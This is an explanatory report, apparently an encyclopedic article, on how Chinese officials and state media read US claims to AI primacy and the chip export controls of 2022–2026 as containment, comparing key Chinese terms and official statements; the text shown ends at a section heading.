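# How China reads American claims to AI primacy as technological containment

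## What has the United States said and done, and what does "containment" mean in Chinese?

AI primacy is the American policy goal of staying ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence. Leaders of both parties have stated this goal, and since October 2022 the United States has backed it with export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods, software or services abroad. The controls apply mainly to the advanced computer chips needed for AI, and mainly affect China. Chinese officials, state media and many scholars treat the statements and the controls as one policy of containment (遏制, *ezhi*), a deliberate effort to stop China from rising. American officials usually give narrower purposes, above all keeping powerful computing away from China's armed forces. Much of the dispute is about the wording of the statements, the rules and the terms used to describe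 them.

### The American statements

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known early statement of the US position at a summit on emerging technologies on 16 September 2022. In the prepared text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that Washington had previously used a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was enough. He rejected that approach, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

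Sullivan was speaking of foundational technologies, though people often quote the line as if it were about AI. His example was advanced logic and memory chips, but earlier in the speech he had included AI in a family of computing technologies in which he called leadership a national security imperative. Drawing on that year's sanctions on Russia, he also argued that export controls could be more than a preventive tool because they could "impose costs on adversaries" and wear down their armies over time. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued the first sweeping chip controls on China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quoted Sullivan's speech to explain them, and CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the new rules a fundamental change of strategy.

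Donald Trump's second administration used stronger language. On the first page of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July under the banner "Winning the Race", Trump wrote that with global competitors racing to exploit the new technologies, the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan itself, as quoted by Asia Times, begins with a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. Yet the plan relies less on restriction than Biden's policy did. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, contrasts Biden's heavy reliance on chip controls with Trump's promotion of American AI exports (CNAS, 2025). In the plan, dominance largely means getting the rest of the world to build on American chips and models.

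By 2026 Trump had reduced the idea to a slogan. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the day before. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang's Associated Press report, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In the same report, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warns against losing "our edge" to China, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, asks for a slower pace. Primacy has support in both parties, but in 2026 it competed with worries about safety.

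The three formulas describe different goals. A lead can be large or small, and another country can still be a strong second. Unchallenged dominance rules out an equal. "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests a race with a finishing line, after which second place is worth little. A listener in Beijing who hears all three as one policy overlooks some real differences, though American officials have done little to distinguish them.

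### Why chips, and how a control works

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers. To train it, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts those numbers. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The most important properties of a chip are how fast it calculates, how fast its memory supplies data, and how fast it exchanges results with neighboring chips, since training spreads the work over thousands of them. Running a finished model also takes chips. A country with too few good chips can still do AI research, but it trains fewer and smaller models and serves fewer users.

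Few companies can make these chips or the machines used to produce them. The American firm Nvidia designs the leading GPUs. The Dutch firm ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials supply chipmaking machinery. A government with influence over a few firms can therefore affect the whole supply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the American export control system. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a background study for members of Congress, describes its three main instruments. The first is a list of goods for which BIS sets technical thresholds; a chip above them needs a licence for certain destinations. The second is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and persons whom BIS considers a risk. Anyone selling them controlled goods needs a licence,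 whatever the country. The third, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which nearly all advanced chipmaking uses. BIS first used this rule against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2020.

Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives strong reasons, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay supply to American customers and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers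 in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

Thresholds also encourage companies to design chips that fall below them. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, the company released versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model. BIS then controlled those versions too, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In 2025 BIS controlled the H20 as well, before approving it for sale. Some of the growth of the rules since 2022 comes from BIS responding to these redesigned chips. American officials see this as closing loopholes, but Chinese buyers see the limit change each time a supplier complies with it.

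### The controls, October 2022 to November 2026

The entries up to September 2025 rest mainly on the Congressional Research Service, the later ones on BIS's own documents.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China.
- December 2024: BIS controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and adds 140 names to the Entity List.
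- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with China in the most restricted tier.
- March to May 2025: the Trump administration lists 42 more Chinese entities, restricts the H20 and announces the end of the Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves the H20 for sale in China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the American government.
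- September 2025: BIS lists 23 more Chinese entities and publishes a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.
- November 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year; it later prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- January 2026: BIS opens the H200 to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS issues guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies still need licences for their units outside China.
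- November 2026: BIS restricts remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies through data centres abroad.

The suspension appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). According to the bureau's May guidance (2026), the requirement for units abroad dates to November 2023.

The last entry closes a gap in the earlier ones, which still let a Chinese company that could not import a chip rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence for advanced American chips if it supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting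 GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That comes to about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule, a small cluster by the standards of the leading laboratories. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which had never been enforced.

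Washington loosened the rules in August 2025 and January 2026 and put the affiliates rule on hold, while it was also negotiating with Beijing over trade. Morrison Foerster still sees a clear long-term trend of expansion, "albeit in fits and starts", and the listed measures support that view. A year earlier, the Chinese business magazine Caixin had summed up the same record in its *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), which begins in August 2022 with limits on chip design software. Its entries appear under the heading "Major U.S.-led Efforts to Limit China's Chip and AI Ambitions".

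### The Chinese vocabulary

In English, "containment" recalls the Cold War. The American diplomat George Kennan gave the word its political meaning in 1947, when he proposed a long and patient containment of the Soviet Union's "expansive tendencies". The policy targeted Soviet power beyond Soviet borders. The United States built alliances around the Soviet bloc, gave aid to threatened governments and joined its allies in keeping strategic goods from communist countries, including China. Kennan expected that the Soviet Union would eventually mellow or break up if it could not expand.

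遏制 (*ezhi*), the standard Chinese translation of "containment", is also an ordinary verb meaning to check or hold back, and Chinese newspapers use it of inflation, corruption and epidemics. Applied to American policy, it still recalls the Cold War, but the accusation is that the United States is holding back China's own rise in industry, technology and income. A measure that has nothing to do with Chinese expansion abroad can therefore count as *ezhi* if it keeps Chinese factories from making better chips. American officials can sincerely deny containing China while Chinese officials sincerely accuse them of it, because the two sides have different things in mind. The Americans are thinking of a sealed-off Soviet bloc and of the chipmaking equipment that American firms still sell to China, worth $4.2 billion in 2024 by the Congressional Research Service's figures. The Chinese are thinking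 of the equipment that those firms are barred from selling.

打压 (*daya*), "suppression", is narrower. It is the usual word for measures against particular companies and industries, and someone can complain of suppression without claiming there is a grand plan behind it. The official responses to the November 2026 rule did not go much beyond this kind of complaint. According to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the foreign ministry accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry's Chinese text used neither *ezhi* nor *daya*. Checking which word a speaker chose helps avoid mistaking a narrower complaint for a charge of containment.

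卡脖子 (*qia bozi*), literally "seizing by the neck", describes the position of the victim. English writers usually translate it as "chokepoint", meaning a foreign technology that China depends on and others can cut off. The phrase spread in 2018, after the United States barred American firms from supplying the Chinese telecommunications maker ZTE, nearly halting its business. That year the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 such technologies, including chips and chipmaking machines. The phrase implies a policy of replacing these technologies with domestic ones, which Chinese leaders call self-reliance.

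The term "technological hegemony" (科技霸权, *keji baquan*) accuses the United States of guarding a monopoly for its own sake and using security as the excuse. Scholars writing in English sometimes use "hegemony" neutrally for the position of the strongest state, but *baquan* is pejorative. It suggests rule by bullying, and the preamble of China's constitution commits the country to opposing it. American wording has made the accusation easier to make, because "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is close in meaning to *keji baquan*.

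Chinese officials have a set phrase for the charge that the United States uses security as an excuse, 泛化国家安全概念 (*fanhua guojia anquan gainian*). It appears in the first substantive point of the commerce ministry's answer to the November rule, which a Chinese business newspaper printed in full (每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026)). *Fanhua* means to generalise, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) translates it that way; Xinhua has the more natural "overstretched" for the foreign ministry's version of the same charge. To say that a government has stretched national security too far is to accept that it may restrict trade for security up to some point, so the disagreement is about where the limit lies. China could hardly reject all such restrictions, since it has put export controls of its own on gallium,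 germanium and rare earth magnets.

Finally, the "right to development" (发展权, *fazhan quan*) turns a commercial grievance into a moral one. The United Nations General Assembly declared this right in 1986, with only the United States voting against. The declaration assigns it to "every human person and all peoples", but Chinese officials usually speak of it as a right of the nation, which other states violate when they obstruct its progress. On this view, China is entitled to advanced technology, and withholding it deprives China of its due. American licensing officers assume the opposite, that nobody abroad has a claim on American chips.

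### Three aims that a control may serve

Whether a control counts as containment depends a good deal on its aim, and three possible aims are easy to confuse.

Military denial means keeping a technology from China's armed forces. BIS justified its October 2022 rules this way, citing in its press release China's ability "to produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction" (quoted in a law firm's summary, Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022). If military denial were the only aim, Washington would not object to a Chinese hospital or online shop having the best chips on the market, as long as the chips stayed there. American officials doubt that the chips would stay there, because China's policy of military-civil fusion seeks to put commercial advances to military use. They conclude that keeping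 chips from the military requires controlling the supply to everyone in China.

Lead-keeping means staying ahead of China in both civilian and military uses. The January 2026 rule on the H200 is a clear example, because it lets China buy the chip and advance as long as it stays behind the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and said the conditions on sales should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

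Development-blocking means stopping China's progress as such. No American rule gives this as its purpose, but CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* infers it from the pattern of the rules. The study describes how the Biden administration first blocked chips, then the tools for making them, then the components for those tools, and concludes that the sequence "aimed to trap China in a technological cul-de-sac". This interpretation comes from a Washington think tank rather than from Beijing. The Congressional Research Service described the aim more mildly, saying the controls sought to "counter and slow" China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Slowing those efforts is less than stopping them, but it is hard to describe as military denial alone.

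The last two aims, lead-keeping and development-blocking, are the hardest to keep separate. A country that wants to stay two generations ahead can let a rival advance at the same speed. Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" has no such limit, because the lead is largest when the rival stands still. Taken literally, it requires the same measures as development-blocking, whatever the intention behind it.

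A single rule can also mix the aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military and intelligence reasons for its November 2026 rule, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. To address these threats, the rule seeks to "undermine" the ability of companies headquartered in China to train advanced models on American chips, and it applies to a maker of translation software as much as to an arms manufacturer. But BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because it said they do not pose the same threat. These systems earn Chinese internet companies a great deal of money, so a government trying to block China's development as such would have had little reason to exempt them.

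## What do Chinese officials say?

China's official position on the American chip controls comes mostly from foreign and commerce ministry spokespersons answering reporters' questions about each new measure, and occasionally from Xi Jinping, the president and Communist Party leader. Since October 2022, officials have objected to repeated tightening of the controls in much the same terms, but they use the word "containment" sparingly.

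### The first reply and Xi's charge

The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded on 8 October 2022, the day after the Commerce Department announced its first sweeping controls on chip exports. She said that the United States, "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony", was abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies", according to Techlife News' *China Lashes Out at Latest U.S. Export Controls on Chips* (2022). She added that Washington was turning technology and trade into weapons but "will not be able to stop China's development", according to Jeong, in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. Mao did not mention containment, but saying that the United States cannot stop China's development implies that it is trying to. Two days later, China Daily (2022) published her remarks alongside those of experts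 who more bluntly called the controls part of a systematic push "to contain China's rise in technology".

On 13 October 2022 a reporter asked Mao about the broader idea behind AI primacy, the American government's stated priority of "maintaining an enduring competitive edge" over China. Mao criticised a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" and said that China and the United States, as the largest developing and developed countries, shared a responsibility for peace and prosperity, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2022). Mao had an obvious chance to allege containment, but her opening remarks criticised the American outlook instead.

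Five months later, on 6 March 2023, Xi told members of China's top political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" against China (全方位的遏制、围堵、打压). The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2023) printed the Chinese text. Naming the United States was unusual for Xi, who had generally avoided criticising it directly in public (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023, *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*). The next day, Qin Gang focused on the United States in his first press conference as foreign minister, DW reported. He argued that what Washington called competition was really containment and suppression.

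Xi's sentence covers much more than the chip controls, though people often cite it as his verdict on them. He was reviewing the five years since the 2017 party congress, which also included the tariff war and the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei, and the sentence does not mention chips or AI. His listeners came from business associations, and his main theme, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2023), was that private entrepreneurs should regain their confidence because the party counted them as its own people. China's economy had grown by only 3% in 2022. Xi listed Western containment alongside the pandemic and the pressure on growth as reasons the period had been hard, then praised the country for coming through it. The charge therefore also served to explain disappointing results to people who had felt them. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made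 the similar point that Xi was blaming Washington for many of Beijing's problems.

### What Xi told Biden

After a summit, each government publishes a readout, its own summary of the conversation. Readouts are selective, but they are good evidence of what a government wants others to think its leader said.

Xi met Biden near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Xi said that China "has no plan to surpass or unseat the United States" and that the United States, in turn, should not "scheme to suppress and contain China". Turning to export controls, investment screening and sanctions, he said that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development". In his view, it also took away a right to development that belonged to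 the Chinese people. He asked Biden to lift the sanctions.

This is the most explicit official statement of the containment reading applied to technology. The Chinese sentence uses both of the main terms to describe Washington as suppressing (*daya*) Chinese technology in order to contain (*ezhi*) China's development. The words "nothing but" rule out any other purpose, such as keeping chips from the armed forces.

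According to the same readout, Biden denied this, saying that the United States was glad to see China prosper and did not seek to "contain or suppress China's development". The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* compared the two governments' accounts and found that Biden had presented the technology restrictions as necessary for security and said they would continue, while Xi did not accept that they concerned American national security.

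Xi took a harder tone when he and Biden spoke by telephone on 2 April 2024. American officials had begun to describe their policy as "de-risking", meaning a limited reduction of dependence on China. Xi replied that the growing list of sanctioned Chinese companies was "not 'de-risking,' but creating risks", according to the English readout published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024). He said China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States was "adamant on containing China's hi-tech development" and on depriving China of its legitimate right to development.

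The official English translation is stronger than the Chinese here. It uses "containing" for the Chinese verb *daya*, which Hong Kong Free Press' *Phone call sees Joe Biden and Xi Jinping clash* (2024) translates as "suppressing". A count of "containment" in the English readouts will therefore include this statement, while a count based on the Chinese will not. The holder of the right also changed between the two conversations, from the Chinese people in 2023 to China in 2024. According to Hong Kong Free Press, the White House said Biden had told Xi that the United States would keep preventing the use of advanced technology against its security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment".

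### The stock reply

Spokespersons mostly follow a formula. On 16 May 2025, Lin Jian of the foreign ministry responded to American guidance that warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. *China urges US to stop tech suppression* (Zhao, 2025) reports that Lin accused Washington of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and imposing "malicious blockades and suppression" on China's chips and AI industry. Lin also promised to safeguard China's "development rights".

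The complaint had more substance than usual because the guidance discouraged buyers outside China from using a Chinese product, whereas earlier controls had withheld American products from Chinese buyers. BIS's legal argument was that Huawei had probably had the chips made with American technology and without the required licence. Still, it is easier to see how the warning protects an American lead than how it keeps anything from China's army, which could go on using the chips.

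A year later, the commerce ministry's language was much drier. On 4 June 2026 its spokeswoman, He Yongqian, was asked about an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip rules. She said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "in the name of national security" and urged it to "stop discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). She made a trade complaint, about unequal treatment and damaged supply chains, and offered no theory of Washington's ultimate aim.

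The next day, Mao Ning answered a question about Western reports of an AI race between China and the United States without making any accusation. In Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), Mao said AI "should not be owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry". Mao then listed China's own proposals, including a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. This official alternative to primacy rejects the idea of a race, and so avoids saying who should win.

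Officials can also use the formula to avoid a question. On 12 November 2026 a reporter asked about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several of Nvidia's H200 chips despite the controls. The university, in Xi'an, is known for its defence research, so the question touched on the American worry that chips sold to China end up with its military. Mao said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and that China opposed the overstretching of national security, "discriminatory lists" and the unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She did not say whether the university had the chips or what it would use them for.

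### Four days in November 2026

Chinese officials take different roles in responding to American measures, as with the rule on remote access to chips that Washington issued on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. It also called the United States "the global leader" in the field. Megaspeed International, in Singapore, was one company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

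The foreign ministry responded first, on the afternoon of 17 November. According to Xinhua, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States was interfering in normal trade between China and other countries and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. He called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The Chinese text, carried by the business news service Yicai (2026), uses *daya* for "suppressing" and does not use *ezhi* ("contain").

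Guo's label "long-arm jurisdiction" fits the rule better than "coercion" does. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is the Chinese term for applying American law to conduct abroad, and the rule does this by covering data centres anywhere in the world. "Coercion" usually means pressing someone to change their behaviour. The rule puts that kind of pressure on a data centre in Malaysia, which may have to choose between American chips and big Chinese customers. But the rule sets no condition that China could meet to have the restriction lifted, so for China "denial" would be more accurate.

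The commerce ministry replied that evening. It did not mention suppression, but it made a more specific threat than Guo, who had promised "necessary" steps. The ministry said that China would take countermeasures (反制措施) if Washington persisted, according to the text printed by 每日经济新闻. It also said that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two heads of state, and it invited the United States back to consultation, as Global Times translated it. Trump was due in Shenzhen the next day for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. By appealing to what he and Xi had agreed, the ministry could condemn the rule without condemning him. A week later, the ministry extended its suspension of a ban on selling certain minerals to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

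In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), delivered on 18 November, Xi told business leaders that "unilateralism and protectionism are rampant" but did not say who was responsible. He asked whether the region should "open doors or close doors" and said history taught that "opening doors brings progress while closing doors leaves one behind". The ministries had accused Washington of disrupting industrial and supply chains, whereas Xi called for keeping them "stable and unimpeded". Listeners who had followed the news could tell that he meant Washington, while others would have heard an invitation to companies to invest in a large and open market. In AsiaOne's *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* (2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that the message would probably appeal to many developing countries and helped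 Beijing contrast its technology strategy with Washington's.

Xi met Trump on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention export controls, suppression or containment. Xi spoke of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. On AI, he talked about guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control.

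### The accusation as an argument

Officials rarely set out their reasoning in full. Xi's remarks to Biden in November 2023 come closest, and with the spokespersons' replies added, the argument runs like this:

1. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and computing, including through companies in third countries.
2. These restrictions hold back China's high-tech industries.
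3. National security does not justify restrictions this broad.
4. Their real purpose is to preserve American dominance by stopping China's rise.
5. China has a right to development, which such restrictions violate.

The conclusion is that the controls are a policy of containment, and an unjust one.

American documents establish the first premise. The second is plausible, since BIS wrote that the November rule should undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, though Chinese officials give no figures for the damage. They also insist that China's development cannot be stopped. The two claims are compatible, because an attempt at containment can fail. The fifth premise is a moral claim that American officials do not share.

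Officials repeat the third premise but do not argue for it. They do not say which restrictions national security would justify, or how Washington could let chips into China while keeping them out of military laboratories. Mao did not address this problem when asked about the university in Xi'an.

The fourth premise is the only one that officials assert without evidence, and the charge of containment depends on it. It does not follow from the third. A government can stretch national security too far because it is overcautious, because it cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones, or because it wants to stay ahead but does not object to China advancing. In 2022 Mao asserted that the motive was the need to maintain hegemony. In 2023 Xi described what the controls do and then asserted their purpose, without arguing for the link.

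Officials could have made a better case than this. Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" and the White House's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance are public and bear on American purpose, but neither of the November 2026 replies quotes them. Besides politicians' slogans, the ministries could have cited Morrison Foerster, a law firm with no stake in Beijing's case, which described the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for "military and civilian purposes". That would not prove an intention to stop China's rise, but it would be evidence that the aim goes beyond the military.

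American officials contest the third and fourth premises. The White House defended the breadth of the controls by saying that they did not unduly limit trade, and Biden denied the motive by saying that he did not seek to contain China. Neither side disputes that the controls exist or that they are meant to deny China something.

### Who says "containment", and when

The table shows the main statements in order. "Implied" means that the speaker accused Washington of suppressing or trying to stop Chinese development without using the word "containment".

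| Date | Speaker and audience | Characteristic wording | Containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Oct 2022 | Foreign ministry, to reporters | "maliciously block and suppress" | Implied |
| 6 Mar 2023 | Xi, to Chinese business delegates | "containment, encirclement and suppression" | Named |
| 15 Nov 2023 | Xi, to Biden | "suppress and contain China" | Named |
| 2 Apr 2024 | Xi, to Biden | "containing" in English, *daya* in Chinese | Named in English, implied in Chinese |
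| 16 May 2025 | Foreign ministry, to reporters | "malicious blockades and suppression" | Implied |
| 4 Jun 2026 | Commerce ministry, to reporters | "discriminatory measures" | Absent |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Foreign ministry, to reporters | "unjustifiably suppressing" | Implied |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Commerce ministry, written reply | abuse of export controls, "countermeasures" | Absent |
| 18 Nov 2026 | Xi, to APEC business leaders | "unilateralism and protectionism" | Absent |
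| 19 Nov 2026 | Xi, to Trump | "address each other's concerns" | Absent |

The foreign ministry speaks of suppression and bullying because its job is to defend China's standing. The commerce ministry has to negotiate with the American department that writes the rules, so it keeps to trade law, supply chains and possible retaliation. Neither changes its language much from year to year, although the foreign ministry's reply of November 2026 did not repeat the word "hegemony", which the ministry had used in October 2022.

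Xi's language changes far more. In 2023 he used the strongest words of anyone in the table, first to a domestic audience and then to the American president in person. In November 2026 he used the mildest, days after Washington had extended its controls to data centres around the world and just after both ministries had condemned the new rule. The change is more likely to reflect relations with Washington than any loosening of the controls. Xi and Trump had a trade truce to protect and were due to meet again in Miami in December. Washington had also opened the H200 to case-by-case review in January, which may have softened Xi's tone a little. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 readout is much shorter than the 2023 one and Xi was dealing with a different president. He may also have raised the chip rule at the meeting and had it left out of the published account.

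On 3 December 2026 a reporter asked Mao Ning about a closed hearing in Congress with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Mao replied that China's position on the American chip controls was "consistent" (一贯的), Beijing News (2026) reported. Because Mao was referring to an existing position, the absence of the word "containment" is weak evidence that Beijing has dropped the idea.

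## How do Chinese state media tell the story?

Chinese state media use the word "containment" more freely than the ministries do. They also say more about American motives, which officials mostly assert without explaining. The value of their account depends partly on who runs each outlet and who its audience is.

### Four outlets and their readers

The *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the one closest to the leadership. Officials around the country read it to learn the party line. Some of its weightier commentaries appear under pen names. The paper often uses one of these, Zhong Sheng, for foreign policy; the name literally means "the sound of a bell" and is a pun on "voice of China", according to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026).

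Xinhua, the state news agency, has the rank of a ministry. It publishes official texts, so its reports often just record what a spokesperson said. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), for instance, consists of a foreign ministry spokesman's remarks and one sentence of background.

*China Daily* is an English-language newspaper that the party's publicity department runs mainly for foreigners. The *Global Times* is a tabloid that belongs to the *People's Daily* and is published in Chinese and English. It depends more than its parent on readers and advertisers, whom it attracted with nationalism. Its editors can say things that a ministry would not, and diplomats can dismiss what they say. Foreign journalists often quote it because it is blunt and available in English.

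All four answer to the party, so they are good evidence of what the party allows in print but weaker evidence of what its leaders think. The English-language commentary is the weakest evidence of leaders' views because its purpose is to persuade foreigners. State outlets also print conflicting views. Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest article in Beijing Review, a state magazine for foreign readers, argues that American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance drive each other on, whether or not either government wants that. An editorial accusing Washington of containment carries more authority than a guest article, but neither reveals Xi's private opinion.

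### From "China must not lead" to "monopoly"

In late March 2025 the American intelligence agencies warned that China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, and Washington put dozens more Chinese companies on its control list. Global Times' unsigned column *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) treats both as the latest round of an old routine. It says that Americans respond to each Chinese breakthrough by declaring a new "China threat", and that suppression follows because Washington's logic is that "China must not lead".

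The column quotes no American stating this motive and instead infers it from the timing. The timing is some evidence, since the alarm about Chinese AI did grow after DeepSeek's success. But a government worried about a rival's army would also worry more as the rival's technology improved. The column mentions the American claim that the listed companies wanted the technology for military purposes, but doesn't discuss it further. Its main parallel, with Chinese electric cars, is also loose. Washington protected American carmakers by keeping those cars out of the American market, whereas the chip controls cost American chipmakers sales.

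Sixteen months later, Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), an editorial of 22 July, explained the motive better. Its central comparison comes from a *New York Times* commentary, which said that Americans think of advanced AI as a nuclear weapon, to be guarded jealously, while Chinese think of it as nuclear energy, to be shared and sold. The editorial argues that the first view leads to containment because some Americans believe advanced AI will give whoever controls it an overwhelming military, economic and intelligence advantage. They will therefore want to keep the lead at all costs and will see any country catching up as "a threat to be contained".

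Many people in Washington would recognise themselves in this description. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" expresses much the same belief. The description also explains containment as a result of fear, without assuming a plan to keep China poor. The editorial argues that the fear is mistaken, because models can be copied and retrained at fairly low cost and a monopoly on them will not last. It cites Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, as evidence of China's different approach.

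The nuclear energy comparison helps Beijing less than the editorial implies, because civilian nuclear technology is under some of the strictest export controls in the world. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004, license sales of reactor parts and enrichment equipment and require assurances that the buyer will not use them for weapons. Someone who likened AI to nuclear energy could easily favour controls on chips, though perhaps with clearer rules on how buyers qualify.

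By August the argument had moved to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The White House had accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), a China Daily editorial of 6 August, replied by accusing Washington of hypocrisy. American officials had just settled a voluntary framework for AI companies that would not require government safety tests for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The editorial concluded that American companies were in practice free to use and distil the Chinese models that politicians called dangerous in their speeches.

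The editorial accuses "some in Washington" of trying to curb China's AI industry and attributes this to domestic politics, arguing that blaming China is easier than facing a strong competitor. Its example is a regular Fox News guest who said Chinese money was behind protests against data centres in Utah and later admitted having no evidence. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because a framework that doesn't require safety testing of a model doesn't thereby permit anyone to distil it. Moonshot also published its model for others to build on, while the American companies that complain of distillation keep their models closed and forbid competitors to train on the outputs.

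On 16 September, the week before Xi was due in Washington, a Zhong Sheng commentary in the *People's Daily* made the same complaint. AsiaOne quotes it as saying that distillation is "industry standard practice" when Americans do it and an "attack" when Chinese do, and it calls this "naked double standards". The commentary also argues that the United States is turning an ordinary technique into a security matter to seek a monopoly over the industry. It then offers "constructive and professional" discussions.

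Of the four texts, this is the closest to the leadership. In AsiaOne's account, it makes the fairly narrow accusation that Washington wants a monopoly over one industry. On the same day, the *Global Times* published a much broader charge about an American proposal to slow AI down.

### The slowdown as containment

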